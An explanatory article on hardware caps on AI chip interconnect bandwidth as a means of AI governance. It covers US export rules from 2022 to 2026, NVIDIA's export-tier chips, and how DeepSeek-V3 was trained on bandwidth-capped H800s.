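# Fixed hardware limits on AI chip interconnect bandwidth and cluster size

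## How AI chips are connected, and why training needs more bandwidth than inference

An interconnect limit caps the speed at which AI chips can pass data to one another. These chips, called accelerators, do enormous numbers of multiplications at once; the best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. Developers of the largest AI models join thousands of accelerators into a cluster, which works as a single system and needs fast links between its chips to work well. Governments can therefore regulate clusters through the physical links between chips. Chipmakers have already sold versions of their products with slower links to stay below thresholds in United States export rules. Some researchers propose going further, with hardware that could answer users' requests but could not join the clusters that train leading models. *Computing Power and the Governance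 of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, lists physical limits on chip-to-chip networking among the ways to enforce a ceiling on computing power.

Whether such a cap constrains a cluster depends on what its chips are doing. Pre-training builds a model from scratch by running a vast body of text through the network and adjusting the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to fit the model to a task or a style of answering. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer requests. Proposals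 for interconnect limits mainly target pre-training, which has required the largest clusters.

### From a chip's memory to the internet

Data in AI computing can travel anywhere from a few millimetres to a few thousand kilometres, and the transfer speed falls at each stage. *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an example system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is a single cabinet, or rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs.

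The GPU's own memory is closest to the processing circuits, in stacks of memory chips inside the same sealed package. It holds the weights and the intermediate results of the current calculation, and a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of it. Outside the package, the scale-up network connects the GPUs to each other. In this rack, it consists of NVIDIA's NVLink connections and the switches that route data over them, and every GPU can reach every other at full NVLink speed. A group of accelerators connected this way is called a pod, so this rack is one pod.

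Data travels to a chip in another rack through a network card and the scale-out network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, two standard networking technologies. This network is much slower per chip than the links within a rack, but it can extend across a data centre and connect thousands of GPUs. Data going outside the building must use the internet or a private long-distance line, which all the chips inside share.

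The published speeds below come from NVIDIA's current specification table for the rack. The last row assumes an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second line for comparison, since no standard figure exists at that level. The one-way speeds and the times are calculated assuming that each link runs at its peak speed, which real links rarely do.

| Level | What it joins | Published speed per GPU | Speed in one direction | Time to move 288 GB |
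|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A GPU and its own memory | 19.2 TB/s | Reads and writes share the total | 0.015 seconds |
| Scale-up network | The 72 GPUs in a rack | 3 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | 0.19 seconds |
| Scale-out network | Racks in a data centre | 0.45 TB/s | 0.225 TB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| Internet, at 1 Gb/s | Data centres | None | 0.000125 TB/s | 38 minutes |

To keep pods from merging into a larger machine, an engineer would cap the bandwidth between each pod's scale-up network and everything outside it, leaving the connections inside the pod unchanged.

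### Bits, bytes and directions

Speeds on different data sheets aren't always directly comparable. Makers of network equipment usually count in bits (small "b"), while figures for memory and NVLink are in bytes (capital "B"), and a byte is eight bits. A network link can also carry data both ways at once, and a manufacturer may quote the speed of one direction or the sum of the two.

The launch figures for the Rubin rack put the network inside the rack at nine times the speed of the network between racks. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which compares the rack with its predecessor, gives 3.6 TB/s between two GPUs in the same rack and 1.6 Tb/s between GPUs in different racks. The first figure is in bytes and adds both directions together, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* makes explicit, so it equals 1.8 TB/s each way. The second is in bits and counts one direction,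 so it equals 0.2 TB/s. Ignoring both differences gives a ratio of just over 2, and converting the bits without halving the two-way sum gives 18.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* mistakenly gives the new network card's speed as 1.6 TB/s (terabytes per second) instead of 1.6 Tb/s (terabits per second). Compared with the old card's 800 Gb/s, this makes a doubling look like a sixteenfold increase.

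In September 2026 NVIDIA lowered its published numbers for the rack without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and NVLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The scale-out figure rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. (The older 0.4 TB/s is the same 1.6 Tb/s, counted in both directions and in bytes.) The ratio of NVLink to scale-out bandwidth is therefore now about 6.7, down from nine. Several of NVIDIA's own pages still carry the older numbers, so a cap defined as a fraction of "NVLink speed" would need to specify which figure it uses.

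### Four ways to divide the work

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 2 TB, which fills the memory of seven Rubin GPUs before they store any intermediate results. Engineers therefore split one model across several chips (model parallelism). For training, they also run many copies of the model side by side (data parallelism). A single copy typically occupies dozens or the low hundreds of chips, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), an experimental study of bandwidth caps.

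Three forms of model parallelism matter here, and they need considerably different amounts of bandwidth. For example, a model might have 100 layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and, between layers, represent each token (a fragment of text, about a word or less) as 8,000 two-byte numbers, or 16 kilobytes.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across a group of chips, and each chip multiplies the data by its part of the layer's weights. Each chip then has only a partial result, and the group must combine these results before it can continue. This usually happens twice per layer, or about 200 times in one pass through this model, and involves roughly 16 kilobytes per token each time. The chips have little to do while they wait, so engineers keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links available.

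Pipeline parallelism needs far less bandwidth. It splits the model's layers into consecutive blocks and assigns each block to one chip or group of chips. Data cross between groups only where one block ends and the next begins, with 16 kilobytes per token going forward and, in training, about as much going back. A pipeline can therefore use slower links and span racks.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so at each mixture-of-experts layer a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results must travel back. Since different tokens need different experts, in practice every chip in the group sends data to every other. According to Tom's Hardware, the processors inside NVIDIA's newest NVLink switches are designed to speed up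 this all-to-all traffic.

Data parallelism works differently from all of these, because it connects copies that are already complete. Each copy, which may itself occupy a whole pod, reads its own share of the training data and works out a gradient: a list of corrections with one entry for every weight. The copies then average their lists and all apply the same correction. In the simplest version of the method, with *N* copies, the update at step *t* is

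$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where *w* stands for the weights, *g* with the index *i* for the gradient of copy *i*, and η for a small number that sets the size of the correction. Without the sum, each copy would drift off on its own data, and the result would be *N* mediocre models in place of one good one. With it, *N* copies get through *N* times as much text in each step, which is how a training run can make use of tens of thousands of chips.

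This sum is also what uses the bandwidth. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, however much text the copy has just read. For the trillion-weight model, at two bytes per entry, each copy has to send 2 TB and receive as much at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for one step. If the copy fills a Rubin rack, each of the rack's 72 GPUs exchanges about 28 GB with its counterparts in the other racks, which takes about an eighth of a second on the rack's normal scale-out links.

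### Why copies in service can ignore one another

Model parallelism works in inference much as it does in training. Chips still combine tensor slices and send tokens to their experts, and this traffic stays within the group of chips that holds each copy of the model. Inference doesn't change the weights, so there are no gradients to average across copies, and a copy answering one user doesn't need anything that another copy has computed for someone else.

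The traffic across the pod's border then consists of the question coming in and the answer going out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume two bytes per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 kilobytes, regardless of the model's size. They estimate that training needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. Pictures and video are bulkier than text, but in their tests these also needed much less communication than training. A pod still needs one large transfer to load the model's weights before it starts work, and a scheme with a strict cap has to make some allowance for it.

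Because of this asymmetry, a cap on bandwidth between pods should hurt training far more than inference, and every interconnect limit relies on this. On a one-gigabit line serving the whole rack, sending the 2 TB gradient would take about four and a half hours, and training would have to repeat that at every step. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very little bandwidth to anything else, enough for the tokens of inference but too little for the gradients of training. They see it as a way for one country to check that another is not secretly training a large model. They consider it an advantage that inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to read the other side's code.

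The premise depends on conditions that have mostly held together for the largest models of the past few years. It applies only to training runs too big for one pod. A run that keeps 10,000 chips busy for three months would take 72 of the same chips about 35 years, so its developer must spread it over many pods and accept slower communication between them. A fine-tuning job that 72 chips can finish in a weekend never sends a gradient outside the pod, so the cap does not affect it.

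The premise also assumes that the copies synchronise at every step. Standard methods do this, but low-communication methods let each pod train alone for hundreds of steps between synchronisations. Scher and Thiergart, as well as Sarbakysh and Moskvin, treat progress on these methods as a leading threat to the idea of fixed hardware limits.

Finally, the model has to fit inside one pod. Otherwise, some of the model-parallel traffic crosses the pod's border and the cap starts to slow inference as well. A full Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, ample for a trillion weights. NVIDIA's eight-GPU Rubin server has 2 TB, according to TechRadar's report of the revised figures. A trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight would fill that, leaving no memory for processing requests.

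## Export-tier chips and the rules that shaped them, 2022 to 2026

The United States has already used chip-to-chip bandwidth as a legal threshold, though to slow China's progress in AI rather than to limit communication between pods. For about a year from October 2022, an AI chip's bandwidth to other chips helped determine whether American companies needed a licence to sell it to China. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its two leading chips with slower NVLink connections. The government then dropped the bandwidth test, and the main data-centre chips NVIDIA has sold to China since then have full-speed links.

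### The October 2022 rule and the chips with slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, introduced the threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a category for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, to the list of controlled goods. A chip belonged to the category only if it met both of these conditions:

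- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to its working memory.
- Its computing speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. Exporters needed a licence to send such chips to China, and the bureau would refuse applications by default.

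The two thresholds closely match the A100, which had been NVIDIA's main AI chip since 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s in total. The newer H100 was far above both thresholds, at 15,832 and 900 GB/s.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could take it out of the category by lowering either number. Customers pay mainly for computing speed, so NVIDIA lowered the link bandwidth. The A800 is an A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 600, and the H800 is an H100 with 400 instead of 900. Both kept their computing speed for AI, though the H800 lost most of its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI training does not. NVIDIA could therefore export the H800 to China without a 3A090 licence, even though the chip's computing speed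 was more than three times the threshold.

The choice of 400 GB/s makes more sense when each chip's PCIe connection is also counted. PCIe, the standard link between a processor and the rest of its server, carries 64 GB/s on the A100 generation and 128 GB/s on the H100 generation, counting both directions. Adding this to NVLink bandwidth gives totals of 664 GB/s for the A100, 464 for the A800, 1,028 for the H100 and 528 for the H800. Each NVLink link on these chips carries 50 GB/s, so 400 GB/s is eight links. A ninth link would have taken the H800 to 578 GB/s, still below the threshold, and a tenth would have taken it over.

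The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the threshold bandwidth, so a chip that software could restore to full speed would still have needed a licence. But BIS took a chip's speed to be the highest figure its maker claimed in a manual or brochure, and the rule did not require anyone to measure the links or try to unlock them.

### October 2023: computing speed and density replace bandwidth

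A year later the bureau rewrote the category, announcing in a press release that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a way of identifying restricted chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the government had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. That passage does not name the chips or give measurements, but the description fits the H800, which differed from a controlled chip mainly in its interconnect.

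The rule is unclear about whether it keeps the transfer-rate parameter. When a commenter asked BIS to define how exporters should calculate the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was retaining the parameter in the revised category, but the revised text of 3A090 contains no bandwidth condition. The parameter remains only in a lower category, 3A991, with a threshold of 150 GB/s. That category's controls are for anti-terrorism purposes and apply to destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

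Two measures replaced it. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a more clearly defined version of the 2022 computing measure. Commenters had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry, so the bureau chose one operation to count, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Most of the computation in AI models consists of these steps.

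$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 reflects the industry convention of counting each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values, and if different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. The rule excludes speed gains from sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero and can double its nominal speed. NVIDIA's headline figures often include those gains.

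The second measure divides this number by the size of the chip:

$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area (mm}^2)}$$

The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips. Counting packages with several dies is complicated and is discussed later.

For the H100, NVIDIA's specifications give 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, on a die of 814 mm²:

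$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times 494.75 \times 16 = 15{,}832 \qquad \text{Performance density} = \frac{15{,}832}{814} \approx 19.4$$

The H20, the chip NVIDIA designed for China after this rule, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulates, on a die of the same size:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times 74 \times 16 = 2{,}368 \qquad \text{Performance density} = \frac{2{,}368}{814} \approx 2.9$$

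The rule sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. The consequences shown are for exports to China.

| Tier | A chip belongs to it if | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
| 3A090.b | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter may notify the bureau instead, which has 25 days to object |

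The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100, so both immediately fell into the upper tier. The H20 falls into neither tier because its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density is a little below 3.2. NVIDIA therefore did not have to notify the bureau before shipping it.

The density thresholds are meant to stop buyers from matching restricted chips with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips, a workaround that BIS describes. For example, three chips that each had a TPP of 2,000 and a 200 mm² die would together outperform a chip at the 4,800 limit while using less silicon than one H100. Such a chip would pass the TPP thresholds alone, but its density of 10 puts it in the upper tier.

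To stay outside both tiers, a designer has to spread modest computing power over a large die. A chip with a total processing performance just under 2,400 needs a die larger than 750 mm². This is why the H20 has a die as large as the H100's but about 15% of its computing speed. Most of the computing capacity on the H20's die is switched off, but the formula still counts the area it occupies.

The density test makes pooling chips expensive but does not limit it. The rule does not restrict how many H20s a customer can buy or how the customer connects them, and about seven H20s equal one H100 in TPP.

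### The H20, from free sale to licence and back

Once the export rule no longer tested interconnect bandwidth, NVIDIA had no regulatory reason to slow the H20's links or memory. The H20 has the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100, and its memory is faster, at 4.0 TB/s against 3.35. Relative to its computing speed, it has almost seven times the H100's link bandwidth. It has a slower processor but faster links than the H800, its predecessor in the Chinese market. Generating text token by token depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 serves models much better than its TPP would suggest.

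The US government briefly closed this route too. In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again, through a notice to a company instead of a published rule. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July NVIDIA said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. They granted the first in August and expected 15% of the revenue in return.

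### January 2026: two ceilings for H200-class chips

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which NVIDIA sold worldwide from 2024, rather than an export-tier chip. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that his administration would allow sales of it to China, along with AMD's competing MI325X, for a 25% fee to the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Exports of eligible chips to China still need a licence, but BIS now judges each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

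A chip is eligible if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, is just under both limits, so the limits probably reflect that chip's specifications more than any technical boundary.

In 2022, the government restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the restrictions by designing a chip that failed one of them. In 2026, a chip may get lenient treatment only if it stays within both limits, so a manufacturer can no longer make up for raising one number by cutting the other.

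The rule also caps a company's exports of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product it has shipped to customers in the United States. The applicant must show that the sales will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users from China and seven other countries.

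The current rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, but applicants must declare it, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the real figure is no higher than the declared one. BIS defines interconnect bandwidth more carefully than it did in 2022, as the two-way rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the bus to the rest of the server but excluding connections to other chips in the same package. The H200's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth would have failed the 2022 test but does not affect its eligibility under the current rule.

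The laboratory may test a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. The exporter must also explain any change to the specifications since launch, which could reveal a hastily modified version. These checks go well beyond the brochure standard of 2022, but they still concern the chip as it leaves the United States. The rule does not require testing whether a later owner could raise the chip's speed.

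The six chips compare as follows. NVLink bandwidth is the total for both directions and excludes PCIe. The figures are NVIDIA's specifications for the versions used in eight-GPU servers, except for the H20, whose specifications the trade press reported in late 2023.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | Rule it was built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | None; above both 2022 thresholds |
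| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | None; above both 2022 thresholds |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | October 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | October 2023 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | None; the January 2026 ceilings sit above it |

### What has reached China

In mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then the Chinese government was as much of an obstacle as the American one, because Chinese companies also needed its permission to import the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries to ByteDance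 and Tencent in August. The US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

NVIDIA's sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. NVIDIA did not disclose how much of that came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and that its sales forecast included none. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she gave no reason.

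Both outlets also cite a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These numbers are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Either NVIDIA had not booked most of that stock as sales in the quarter or the Reuters estimate is too high. At the end of November 2026, American law allowed exports under license, but NVIDIA was making no new deliveries that way.

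### Counting the cluster instead of the chip

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the earlier chip thresholds did not by themselves prevent. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips in third countries, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop companies evading the limits on physical shipments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

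The new threshold applies to a whole data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply controlled chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At 15,832 TPP each, it equals 758. Operators who already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

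This rule is relevant to interconnect limits because its total can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that a digital link between sites is sufficient. BIS had taken a narrower view in its separate 2023 controls on supercomputers, explaining that a supercomputer typically has thousands of processor cores in one location on a high-speed network, and that computers connected over long distances through the internet did not fit its definition. Training methods that can tolerate slow links weaken that distinction. A limit on the total computing power a customer uses across all locations does not depend on how well the chips communicate, but unlike a physical cap, it depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are and reporting honestly.

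### How much the precedent says about a physical cap

The A800 and H800 are good evidence that manufacturers can quickly produce chips with slower links and sell them. NVIDIA announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule and did not need to design a new chip. If a government wanted chips with limited networking, engineering a slower variant would probably not be the main difficulty.

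Export-tier chips are much weaker evidence about whether a cap can prevent frontier training, because the proposals target the links between pods. The 2022 test counted all of a chip's connections together and let the maker choose which to slow down. NVIDIA slowed NVLink, which connects chips inside a server, and left the scale-out network as fast as before.

Moving one gigabyte between two chips in the same server takes at least 2.2 milliseconds on an H100 and 5 milliseconds on an H800. Between servers, both chips typically use a 400 Gb/s network card, which needs at least 20 milliseconds for the same transfer. The cap therefore slowed tensor and expert parallelism within a server, but not the exchange of gradients between copies of the model. An owner could join as many H800s as the network allowed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of them, adapting its methods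 to the slower NVLink.

The level of the cap also matters. An H800 can send 200 GB/s over NVLink in each direction, 1,600 times the speed of a one-gigabit internet line. The bureau's 2023 judgement that the uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training therefore applies to a mild cap on a connection where engineers could work around it. We can't infer from it what would happen to a developer whose pods could exchange only a few megabytes or gigabytes per second.

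The history suggests that a government would need to choose its number carefully. Products close to each threshold soon appeared. NVIDIA legally used the freedom each rule left, first in computing speed and then in memory and links. A cap on only one kind of bandwidth would invite designers to move traffic to whatever connection the definition omits. The 2022 rule avoided the simplest version of this by counting all inputs and outputs together. The 2026 definition does the same but excludes links within a package.

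There is almost no public evidence on whether owners could bypass the caps. When NVIDIA launched the A800, it said that customers could not program the chip to exceed the limit, a property the 2022 wording required. The company has not published a detailed account of how it disabled the links, and no independent laboratory appears to have published an attempt to restore them. There also seems to be no public case of an owner raising an A800 or H800 to full interconnect speed.

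That silence is only weak reassurance, because an owner who succeeded would have had good reason to keep quiet. Owners also had limited motivation to try, since a Chinese company that wanted faster links could rent H100s abroad or buy smuggled ones, and engineers could recover part of the loss in software. A permanent cap on chips that could otherwise join a frontier cluster would give their owner, possibly a state with its own semiconductor laboratories, a much stronger reason to attack the hardware. The export rules included no test of whether a chip could withstand such an owner, and chipmakers did not claim that theirs could.

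## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained on bandwidth-capped H800 chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is probably the best-documented large model trained on a cluster of export-tier chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training run, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), explains how the H800's limits shaped the model.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, and it uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight, for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days for the whole cluster. The rest went to training on longer inputs and to a small amount of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million, excluding DeepSeek's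 earlier research and trial runs.

The H800's capped NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Each GPU also had its own InfiniBand card for traffic between servers, running at 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, in each direction. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek fitted eight of these cards to each server to make up for the slower NVLink, but H100 servers normally have the same cards. Even with the cap, a GPU could send data to other GPUs in its server about four times as fast as to GPUs in other servers.

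### Doing without tensor parallelism

The cap hurt tensor parallelism most, and DeepSeek did not use that method in training. This removed the heaviest load on NVLink but used more memory, since each GPU had to hold whole pieces of the model that it could otherwise have split with its neighbours. DeepSeek saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, and by keeping a running average of the weights in the server's main memory. It describes the extra computation as minor.

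DeepSeek split V3's layers into a pipeline of 16 stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, or eight servers. One copy of the model therefore occupied 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster had room for two.

### Fewer servers for each token

Each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers routes every token to eight of 256 experts. With the experts spread over eight servers, a token's eight experts could in the worst case all be on different servers, and its data would cross InfiniBand eight times.

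DeepSeek changed the model to reduce traffic between servers, putting 32 experts on each server and letting each token use experts on at most four. For each token, the model scores every expert, adds the two highest scores on each server, and picks eight experts from the four servers with the highest totals. InfiniBand then carries the token's data once to each chosen server, and NVLink passes it on to the GPUs that hold the experts. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. However, a token sometimes gets a lower-scoring expert than it would without the limit, and the software is harder to write. DeepSeek tested the routing on small models before using it in V3.

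The scheme puts more traffic on NVLink, the capped link. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink, at 160 GB/s against InfiniBand's 50, could send data to an average of 3.2 experts per server in the time InfiniBand took to deliver it. Across four servers that is about 13 experts, and V3 uses eight. NVLink therefore had spare capacity for expert traffic even after the cut, and the bottleneck was InfiniBand, which American rules had not restricted.

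On an H800, the GPU's own processing units have to relay data between the two networks. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the chip's 132 units to send, forward and receive data and to add up the experts' results on the way back. This let both networks run at full speed at the same time, but left 15% fewer units for training arithmetic. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the relaying.

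### Smaller numbers and overlapping work

DeepSeek also reduced traffic between GPUs by sending tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The results came back in 16 bits because they needed more accuracy. A round trip took three bytes per number instead of four, which cut this traffic by a quarter on both NVLink and InfiniBand. Using 8-bit numbers adds rounding error, but DeepSeek also used them for most of the model's arithmetic, and in trials on models with 16 and 230 billion weights the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. The engineers developed a more compact format for the return trip but left it out of V3 because converting to and from it on the GPU could add 50 to 100% in overhead.

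Even so, DeepSeek estimated that communication would take about as long as computation if the GPUs did one after the other. It designed a schedule called DualPipe to run the two at once. Each GPU handles two batches of data, one going forward through the layers and one coming back with corrections. While the GPU computes on one batch, the other batch's data is in transit. The batches enter the pipeline from opposite ends, which also reduces the time that stages wait for work. DeepSeek still measured about two seconds of waiting in a 20-second step.

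DualPipe mainly relieves the InfiniBand bottleneck by running transfers during computation, without reducing the number of bytes sent. It requires each GPU to hold two sets of weights, and it works only while a transfer takes no longer than the computation it overlaps. With much slower links, the GPUs would finish computing and wait for the transfer.

### Eight separate networks

DeepSeek also wired the cluster in an unusual way. Each server had eight GPUs, each paired with its own InfiniBand card, and the eight pairs connected to eight separate networks, each with its own switches. This design can connect up to 16,384 GPUs with two layers of switches, while a conventional design would need three. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network.

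The layout saves money on switches but does not reduce the load on any link. A GPU that needs to reach one on a different network must first pass its data across the server by NVLink or PCIe, which adds delay and puts more traffic on the capped link. DeepSeek also rewired the cluster into a single network and trained V3 on both versions, at nearly identical speeds of 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens per day. The company installed just over 2,000 GPUs, fewer than the design allows, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints" without saying which ones.

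### What the cap cost DeepSeek

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much faster or cheaper it would have been to train V3 on H100s, and DeepSeek's papers don't make this comparison. The available numbers allow only rough guesses.

DeepSeek-V3's training used 43.7% of the H800's peak speed, or 38.9% under a stricter way of counting. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports tests that reached 40.8% on uncapped H100s. The similar figures are only weak evidence that the cap slowed training very little, because the models and cluster sizes were different and V3's share is overstated. DeepSeek divided by the chip's 16-bit peak while doing most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, where the H800 is twice as fast.

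If DeepSeek lost 15% of its GPU-hours to the 20 reserved processing units, the loss was about 420,000 hours, or $850,000 at the assumed rent. The cap probably did not cause most of that loss, since H100s with the same InfiniBand cards would also have needed to relay data between servers. This figure excludes the engineers' time, which may have cost more.

V3 is often compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, eleven times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats the gap as evidence that better algorithms can make up for restricted hardware. The gap does support that conclusion, but it is weak evidence about the effect of slower links between chips. Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token, and Zhao and colleagues put the training computation per token at 2,448 billion operations for Llama 3.1 and 250 billion for V3. That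 nearly tenfold difference would explain most of the gap if the two companies trained on similar amounts of text.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted in Willison (2025), argued that all of DeepSeek's design decisions make sense only for a company limited to H800s, and that with H100s it would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. He is right about tensor parallelism. But the routing rule, the 8-bit transfers and DualPipe mostly deal with InfiniBand, which is the same for H100 owners, so they are useful to anyone who trains a large mixture-of-experts model across many servers.

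Thompson's argument also bears on whether DeepSeek told the truth about its chips. Allen (2025), who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, points out in *DeepSeek*, written testimony to the US House of Representatives, that a Chinese company with H100s would have had good reason to hide them. He still finds DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s credible, because so many of V3's methods suit slow links between chips. He adds that the company may own other chips, citing an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis of at least 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s.

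### The defence of export controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disputed many commentators' claim that V3 proved export controls had failed. He runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and has long argued for stricter controls. He wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the normal fall in training prices. He noted that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, counting H800s and H20s, and concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. He argued that controls are meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, and that a few tens of thousands were always going to get through.

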